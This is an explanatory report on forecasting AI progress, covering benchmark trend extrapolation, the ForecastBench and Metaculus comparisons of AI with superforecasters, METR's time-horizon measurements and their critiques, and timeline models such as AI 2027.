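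If the recent trends continue from the end of August 2026, AI would match experts on the puzzles by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. On the long tasks, AI was already reaching the level of a skilled generalist and would surpass a committee of experts by mid-2027. These dates come from six of the statistical model's ten runs. The other four fit the scores equally well but put the best AI below the average person on the puzzles. The data cover only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark and include very few human results on the long tasks, so they aren't enough to determine which group of runs is right.

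### Back-tests and the predictions for 2026

In a back-test, a forecaster hides recent results, fits the curve to older ones and checks the predictions against the hidden results. David Owen did this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using training compute to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his finding that the method could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. Ho and colleagues report that Owen found forecasting especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. Averaging many tasks helps because some improve suddenly while others stay flat, so a forecast for one puzzle set deserves less confidence than a forecast for an index.

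Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Some went straight from date or compute to the score, and others first predicted a general measure of ability. One such measure was a combined benchmark score, similar in purpose to the ECI. The other was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points for record-setting models:

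| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The extra stage helped when the forecast started from the date. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the release date and the Chatbot Arena rating, since nearly all leading models had both. They made separate predictions for a simple harness and for the best harness that anyone had published, and the difference was large. On SWE-bench Verified, the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored about 33% with their simple harness and 62% with the best public one. Their predictions for January 2026 can be set beside the best scores at the end of 2025:

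| Benchmark | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

With the best harness, the forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. AI Digest's respondents had predicted 88% and 62%, so their errors were nearly the same as the formula's. Their RE-Bench forecast of 1.1 was much more accurate than the formula's. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their RE-Bench figure might be too low, because METR, which supplied the scores, had not tried hard to get the best out of the models. They also expected reasoning models to make progress faster than their curves implied.

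The simple-harness forecasts are harder to check. Epoch AI ran SWE-bench Verified itself and recorded 77% for Anthropic's model of November 2025, far above the forecast of 54%. However, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026, so the gap may reflect a better harness as well as a better model.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted dates. They expected AI to match RE-Bench's human experts around December 2026, but it did so about a year earlier. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, a range so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong. They expected AI to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, scored 93.9%, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a summary of the company's published results.

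By then the benchmark had become a poor measure of programming, so the forecast may be less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that training data had come to include published solutions. OpenAI also audited the tasks that models often failed, about 28% of the total, and found that at least 59% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that could reject correct answers. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a maximum score of 100%, so part of the late rise they predicted may have come from models that had memorized what the faulty tests required.

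### When AI would match the best forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the forecasting skill of AI systems and superforecasters. Every two weeks the systems receive 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from data series (for example, whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month) and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (for example, whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030). The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, so the Institute adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty.

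In October 2025 the superforecasters had a score of 0.081, better than the 0.101 of GPT-4.5, the best AI model. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. They fitted a straight line because the scores were not close to zero, and compared the result with a recent disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that LEAP's panelists later predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' baseline.

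| Forecaster | Published | AI matches or beats superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Silver | 2025 | In 10 to 15 years |
| Tyler Cowen | 2025 | In 1 to 2 years |
| Fitted line | October 2025 | November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028) |
| LEAP superforecasters, median | February 2026 | 2028 |
| LEAP experts, median | February 2026 | 2030 |
| LEAP public, median | February 2026 | 2033 |

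In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. LEAP's question sets a stricter standard because it asks about beating the baseline.

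The trend line's date was only four months late, while Silver's forecast and all three LEAP medians look much too late. The line's accuracy is partly due to a change in the kind of system competing. Most of the models used to draw the line answered from a basic prompt, but Cassi's system searches for news, breaks questions into smaller ones and combines several models' forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that such harnesses are equivalent to nine months of progress in the underlying models. Without them, parity might have come around April 2027, five months after the line's date instead of four months before it.

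Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the announcement. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human baseline dates from 2024 and comes from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. No AI system released since then has answered the questions those people answered, and the Institute concedes that its statistical method for comparing them becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

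Good Judgment also complains that the AI systems may be copying the market forecast, which systems on the main leaderboard can see when they answer market questions. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with market prices. By August 2026 ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none had reliably beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between them on these questions may therefore mean only that both were about as good as the market.

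Metaculus runs live contests that avoid the frozen baseline. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same new questions. As *FutureEval Spring Results* explains, Metaculus picks the bots by their scores on other questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. The professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts, as Good Judgment recommends. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave what happened about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and 0 means a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series:

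| Contest | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that people still led by a large margin, which was true until mid-2025. People still have an advantage as individuals. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

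A straight line through the first four Metaculus contests would have put the bots further behind, at about −30 by spring 2026. In 2025 a forecaster would have sided with Silver after extending this series, but with Cowen after extending ForecastBench's. The downward trend on Metaculus was mostly noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 10 points, but fitting a line would not have helped a forecaster choose between the two series.

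Cowen was right about short-term questions with clear answers. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people, but judged in August 2026 that they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). It is less clear how AI compares on questions with little data. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

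### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Forecasters could extend a trend on ForecastBench because GPT-4 was already passable at forecasting in 2023. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that trends are often reliable for tasks AI can already do passably, but argues that they mislead people about tasks it can't do at all. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over work whose rules a programmer could write down, but neural networks later learned to do work without being given the rules. A 2016 table of AI's abilities in the *Harvard Business Review* left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, which were among AI's most important abilities by 2025.

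The arithmetic of the logit supports Erdil's view. A score of 0% has no logit, so it can't go on the graph. On a 100-question test, a rise from one correct answer to two changes the logit by 0.7, as much as a rise from 50 to 67, so one lucky guess can determine the slope of the trend line. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them. That error would make the forecast dates too late.

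Forecasts for FrontierMath depend heavily on whether the low scores are included. A logit line from o3's 24% at the end of 2024 to the 40.7% of December 2025 reaches about 55% in September 2026. Starting the line from the 2% record of only weeks before o3's score brings the forecast to about 90%. The actual score was 94%, so dismissing the 2% as a meaningless score from before AI could do the task would have made the forecast much worse. This counts partly against Erdil, since AI was already fairly competent by the end of 2025 and the line fitted only to its competent scores was still far too low.

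The Millennium Prize Problems are a better test of Erdil's claim, because a system that hasn't solved one has no partial score to extrapolate from. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year, and AI solved one in September. Their Brier score was 0.90. This is only one question, but the result fits Erdil's prediction that people who forecast from AI's current abilities will be surprised by new ones.

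Erdil instead asked what a task should require. The human brain shows that a good enough learning algorithm exists, and evolution found it with at most about 10⁴⁵ computing operations. People had used perhaps 10³⁰ on AI, and Erdil expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If success is equally likely at each of the 15 tenfold increases between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the three expected by 2030 give a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halved this to allow for errors in the reasoning, then noted that developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, so the chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be well above 10%.

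That estimate depends on its assumptions at least as heavily as a fitted line does. With an upper limit of 10³⁶ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same calculation gives 50% before the halving. Nobody can score the estimate until 2030. Erdil's reasoning about the order of progress is easier to check. He expected AI to match people at scientific reasoning before movement and perception, because evolution has had far longer to refine the human algorithms for moving and seeing. AI's results in mathematics since then fit that order. For orchestration, Erdil pointed out in 2025 that there were no good benchmarks of remote work, so forecasters had no benchmark trend to extend.

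## Time horizons: measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do without help, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Task length has no upper limit, unlike a benchmark score, so it can put weak and strong models on one scale. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. In 2019, GPT-2 could handle tasks that take people about two seconds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks that take them about 12 hours. Other people who reanalyzed the data found similar rates of growth. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, and during 2026 the tasks became too easy to measure the best models well.

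### How METR finds a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, including these:

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
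| Write a program to convert data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and another in eight counts as four hours long. For tasks without usable times, METR relies on estimates by researchers or other experts.

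The AI then tries each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. The chance of success at a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones.

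Suppose an invented AI makes 100 attempts at each of five task lengths. The best fit has h = 64 minutes and β = 1:

| Human time | Attempts that succeeded | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 85% | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 40% | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 25% | 20% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 6% | 6% |

For a 16-minute task, the formula gives 1/(1 + 16/64) = 80%. The 50% horizon is 64 minutes even though the AI succeeded in only 40% of its attempts at 64-minute tasks, because the results at every length affect the curve.

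The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). In this example it is 16 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a shallower slope of β = 0.6, it would be 6 minutes. Opus 4.6's curve was about that shallow, so its 80% horizon was little more than an hour, while its 50% horizon was 12 hours.

### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). OpenAI's o3, the newest model in the paper, was already well above the line.

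Growth since then has been faster. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, revised the tasks and raised their number to 228. The doubling time then depended on both the starting year and the set of tasks:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
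|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised tasks made progress look faster mainly because they lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks are better but have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The figures in the top row match partly because both trends use the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

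By November 2026 the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, had already estimated tenfold annual growth, up from about threefold annual growth before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could no longer expand that training so quickly.

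Small differences in the doubling time soon add up. The table starts from five hours, roughly the horizon of the best model METR had measured at the end of 2025, and also shows how long AI would take to reach 167 hours, or a month of full-time work:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours | 3 years |
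| 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours | 1 year 10 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 50 hours | 1 year 6 months |
| 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours | 1 year 3 months |

Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a time horizon of one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from five hours at the end of 2025, a horizon that doubled every seven months would reach one month in late 2028, and one that doubled every 3.6 months would reach it in mid-2027.

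Even a large error in the starting horizon shifts the date in this kind of forecast fairly little. If METR's figures were ten times too high for every model, correcting them would delay the date by 3.3 doublings, which is almost two years at the seven-month pace and one year at the 3.6-month pace. An error in the doubling time matters more because its effect grows with every further doubling.

### Running out of long tasks

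To find the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI fails. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The January 2026 version had 31, but METR had human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours.

Opus 4.6 reached the edge of this range in February. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software tasks that took people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

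Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Taken literally, the two figures imply a doubling about every two months. But the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours and overlaps heavily with that for Opus 4.6, so these two models alone are weak evidence on whether the trend had sped up.

The assumed shape of the curve also matters more at the edge of the range. In an example from a March 2026 METR note, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the logistic curve could fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moved its 50% point toward longer tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as solved, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR had also just corrected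 a mistake in its fitting method that had inflated some of these horizons by more than a tenth.

A few tasks could move the result just as far. About 15% of the tasks were public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the difference came from four open-ended machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was unusually good at open-ended machine learning problems in general.

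In May 2026 METR added a preview of Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that still had no published horizon. METR could more reliably measure the 80% horizon, which the panelists had forecast for December, because Mythos Preview's three hours at that success rate was well within the range of the tasks.

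METR released new measurements on November 20. The full title of the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that were more open-ended. Progress remained exponential on some abilities, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgment than on coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

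Longer tasks extend the range, but human times for them are harder to obtain. Timing four people on a 100-hour task takes 400 hours of skilled work even if they all succeed, about a sixth of the total time people spent on attempts in the original paper. Estimating the times takes less work, but METR found that only 80% of its estimates for existing tasks were within a factor of four of the true length.

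### What the reanalyses found

METR publishes its data, so others can check whether the trend depends on how METR handles the times people take. In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

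The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. If METR's times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. A five-hour horizon could then be anything from about 2 to 11 hours. The doubling time would stay the same, because multiplying every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

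METR's March note considered an error in the opposite direction. Some tasks are in the longest group only because someone overestimated their length, so tasks in that group probably take less time on average than recorded. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure of the amount. The two corrections would roughly cancel, but nobody has shown that either one is the right size.

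An error that grows with task length would change the slope of METR's trend line. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, those people would have finished faster than typical professionals, making the recorded lengths of hard tasks too short, and horizons would actually be growing faster than METR estimates. Only METR has the data to test this.

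Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, asked in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each tenfold increase in time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from how well 26 AI systems did on them, then fitted a flexible curve (a spline) relating difficulty to human time.

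The spline was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, meaning that a half-hour task was barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian tested their approach on tasks left out of the fit, it predicted success better than a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The gains were largest for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

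This makes it hard to compare models by ratios of time. The newsletter Understanding AI, describing METR's results, said that GPT-5, with a horizon of about three hours, could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could. That figure is the ratio of the tasks' lengths, and some of the increase came from the flat stretch, where longer tasks were hardly any harder.

The finding casts less doubt on the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart therefore seems to record steadily improving ability at software tasks well, even where its units are misleading.

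The greater problem for forecasts is that the curve could bend again beyond 30 hours, and nobody can tell from shorter tasks whether it will or in which direction. If 200-hour tasks are barely more difficult for AI than 40-hour ones, a small improvement in ability could multiply the horizon by five. If they are much harder than the old pattern implies, the horizon could stall while ability keeps improving.

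*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to the data and finds that they describe the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future. METR prefers an exponential because it fits better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date), and because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. In a METR post written nine months after the paper, one of the method's main authors accepts that horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do everything people can would have an unlimited time horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches one.

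### What a 50% success rate means

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days. Even an 80% success rate is too low for many uses. According to the METR post, some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

METR can't measure a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths, more than it has in total, and almost none could have errors. If mistakes in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect AI would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

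A 50% success rate can also combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks it tried that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only a limited guide to whether a model will succeed at it. An employer who learned to recognize the tasks the model always completes could delegate them with confidence.

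*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* objects to the fixed success rate for a different reason. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so holding AI to 50% at every length probably understates how fast it is catching up with them. In METR's own timing sessions, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the shortest tasks, but in only 286 of 558 (51%) at the longer ones. METR says many of those failures had irrelevant causes, so the figures don't establish 50% as the human level. Even so, they do mean that an AI could match people on very long tasks while failing a good share of them.

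### Other tasks and other people

The horizons apply mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although expensive jobs should generally take longer. METR's author doesn't know why there was no correlation.

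METR has cited similar growth in other fields to support its trend. A critic of the METR graph replied in Transformer that the other benchmarks share its faults, since many of their task lengths are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* argues that companies also train on tasks like METR's own longer ones, many of which are cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. It argues that the trend is unlikely to generalize because these are the skills companies are working hardest to improve. METR's author concedes that automatically marked tests are hard to build without overstating performance on real work.

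A task's measured length also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some programming jobs from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. AI did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A maintainer might need 7 to 24 minutes for the same work.

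Company data published in the fall of 2026 show an even larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For September 1, the estimate for the best AI was 26.7 hours at 80% success, while the internal figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The estimate was therefore 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. When Naam compares the two measures for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

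Those ratios are a strong reason not to use METR's trend to predict how much of an office's work AI can take over, but they are weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation beyond the range METR considered reliable, and some tasks that employees hand to AI may be impossible. If the companies based task length on their own employees' speed, familiarity with the code could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Real tasks are also messier. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though it was improving just as fast on them. They could not rule out slower progress on the full range of work that software engineers do.

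METR agrees with much of this criticism and blames some of the rest on misreadings:

| Misreading or objection | METR's reply |
|---|---|
| The horizon is how long an AI can work by itself | It is the length of the task for a person; AI usually finishes several times faster |
| A model with a 10% longer horizon is better | The error bars are far too wide; Opus 4.5's true horizon could have been 3.5 or 6.5 hours |
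| An eight-hour horizon means AI can do anyone's job for a day | Most jobs require background knowledge, contact with other people, and results that no program can score |
| Doubling the horizon halves the work left for people | AI may fail less often but in more complicated ways, and each failure may take longer to fix |
| There are too few tasks, and many have estimated times | Good tasks are expensive, and the tasks cover such a wide range of lengths that the long-run trend is still clear |

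The last reply was stronger in 2025 than in 2026. A 10,000-fold range of task lengths is wide enough to establish the average growth rate since 2019, but whether growth has sped up depends mostly on recent models and long tasks. The lengths of most long tasks are estimates, and METR's author acknowledges that a consistent error in them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

### Can human time stand in for abstraction?

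METR's rules remove one of the worst problems with ranking tasks by human time, which is that many short tasks can add up to a long one. METR wouldn't count typing out a telephone directory as a long task, because many people could easily divide it up. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

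Among such tasks, length predicts AI success well. In the original data, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates. But a longer task does not always require more abstract reasoning. The 56-minute task in the first table requires it, because the solver must infer conversion rules from examples, while the eight-hour task mostly requires skill at writing fast code.

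The time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard AI will find it when comparing different kinds of task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of almost two hours on METR's software tasks, yet it solved only 6% of the small ConceptARC puzzles when they were shown as images. Weak vision probably explains much of that failure, but the horizon didn't measure it. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, after mathematicians had worked on it for decades, but in METR's November tests it still couldn't design an evaluation that the staff found useful, which takes people far less time.

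Very long tasks raise another difficulty, because people seldom do them alone. Cotra points out that nobody could usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several programmers, but a month-long software project divides fairly well, and teams nearly always break up multi-year projects. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size by having some copies manage others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

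Past a certain length, then, the time a project takes people increasingly reflects how much orchestration it needs. METR's tasks test little orchestration because they are self-contained, and none of those behind the published horizons involves going back and forth with a person, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration. METR's author says there is therefore no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job for three years unaided, or only with a manager's usual feedback.

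One of Cotra's colleagues at METR suggested instead measuring tasks by how long a large team would need. Suppose one programmer would take a year to build an online store and a team could do it in three weeks, while a proof would take a mathematician a year however many colleagues helped. The two tasks are equally long when measured by one person's time, but the proof is much longer when measured by a team's, which is closer to what people mean by a hard problem. But the team's three weeks would include planning, meetings and waiting for one another, so a forecaster still couldn't tell how much of the difficulty came from the work and how much from organizing it.

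## Scenarios, timeline models and individual forecasters

The trend in METR's time horizons can be extended to any future date, but to predict when AI will be able to do a programmer's whole job, a forecaster must also decide how long a horizon the job requires and whether anything will speed up or slow down the trend. A timeline model makes those judgments explicit. The forecaster names the steps between today's AI and a milestone and gives each step a range of possible lengths. A computer then picks a length for every step, thousands of times, to produce a distribution of dates for the milestone.

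The best-known model of this kind accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, but in November 2026 its forecasters concluded that AI was speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

### How the steps add up

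Suppose a milestone requires two steps, one after the other. The first could take one, two or four years, the second could take six months, one year or three years, and each length is equally likely. The table shows the total in years:

| | Second step: 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step: 1 year | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 years | 4.5 | 5 | 7 |

If a writer chooses the middle length for each step, the scenario takes three years. But only four of the nine combinations of lengths finish within three years, and the median is four years. A step can run late by much more than it can finish early, so a scenario built from middle-length steps tends to end sooner than the median forecast.

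In 2020, Ajeya Cotra built an influential early model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, known as the biological anchors report. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimates ran from about 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a human brain performs while growing up, to about 10⁴¹, a guess at the total for all of evolution. Cotra then forecast hardware prices, better algorithms and company spending to find when developers could afford each amount. The median date was around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. It is too early to score either forecast, but a ten-year change in two years shows how much they depended on judgment.

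### The superhuman coder

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they accepted a tradeoff, because each added detail makes a story less likely to come true but easier to check. When they started writing, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median. By publication, they still thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note to the scenario's website in November 2025 to clarify this.

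A supplement to the scenario modeled when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer at 30 times the speed, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for each engineer it employs. The definition includes carrying out experiments but not choosing them, so it leaves out part of a research manager's job.

Lifland and the other modelers used two methods. One extended METR's time horizons until they reached the length a superhuman coder would need. The other started from the date when AI would saturate RE-Bench, the set of machine learning problems, and added time for everything RE-Bench leaves out, such as larger codebases, poorer feedback and working on several projects at once. They had to estimate most of those delays by judgment.

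In the first method, they gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth and to something faster, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T and the horizon starts at h₀, the horizon after time t is

h₀ × (1 − 0.1t/T)^(−6.6)

which becomes infinite when t reaches 10T. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, AI would have an unlimited horizon in less than four years, wherever it started:

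| Doublings needed | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (about a thousandfold) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 (about a millionfold) | 90 months | 40 months |
| 40 (about a trillionfold) | 180 months | 44 months |

This was the main target of a long critique in June 2025 by titotal, the Forum writer who later worked through the fault in LEAP's report. If AI's present horizon were a million times shorter, the number of doublings needed would rise from 20 to 40, but the accelerating forecast would move back by less than five months. The model's date therefore depends very little on what AI can do now. titotal also argued that the accelerating curve fitted METR's past data poorly, and noticed that a graph the AI Futures Project had shared showed a curve the model did not produce.

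Lifland accepted several of the corrections and revised the model, but defended faster-than-exponential growth, arguing that an AI able to do every task would have an unlimited horizon. That is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show when the acceleration will start or that 10% is the right rate.

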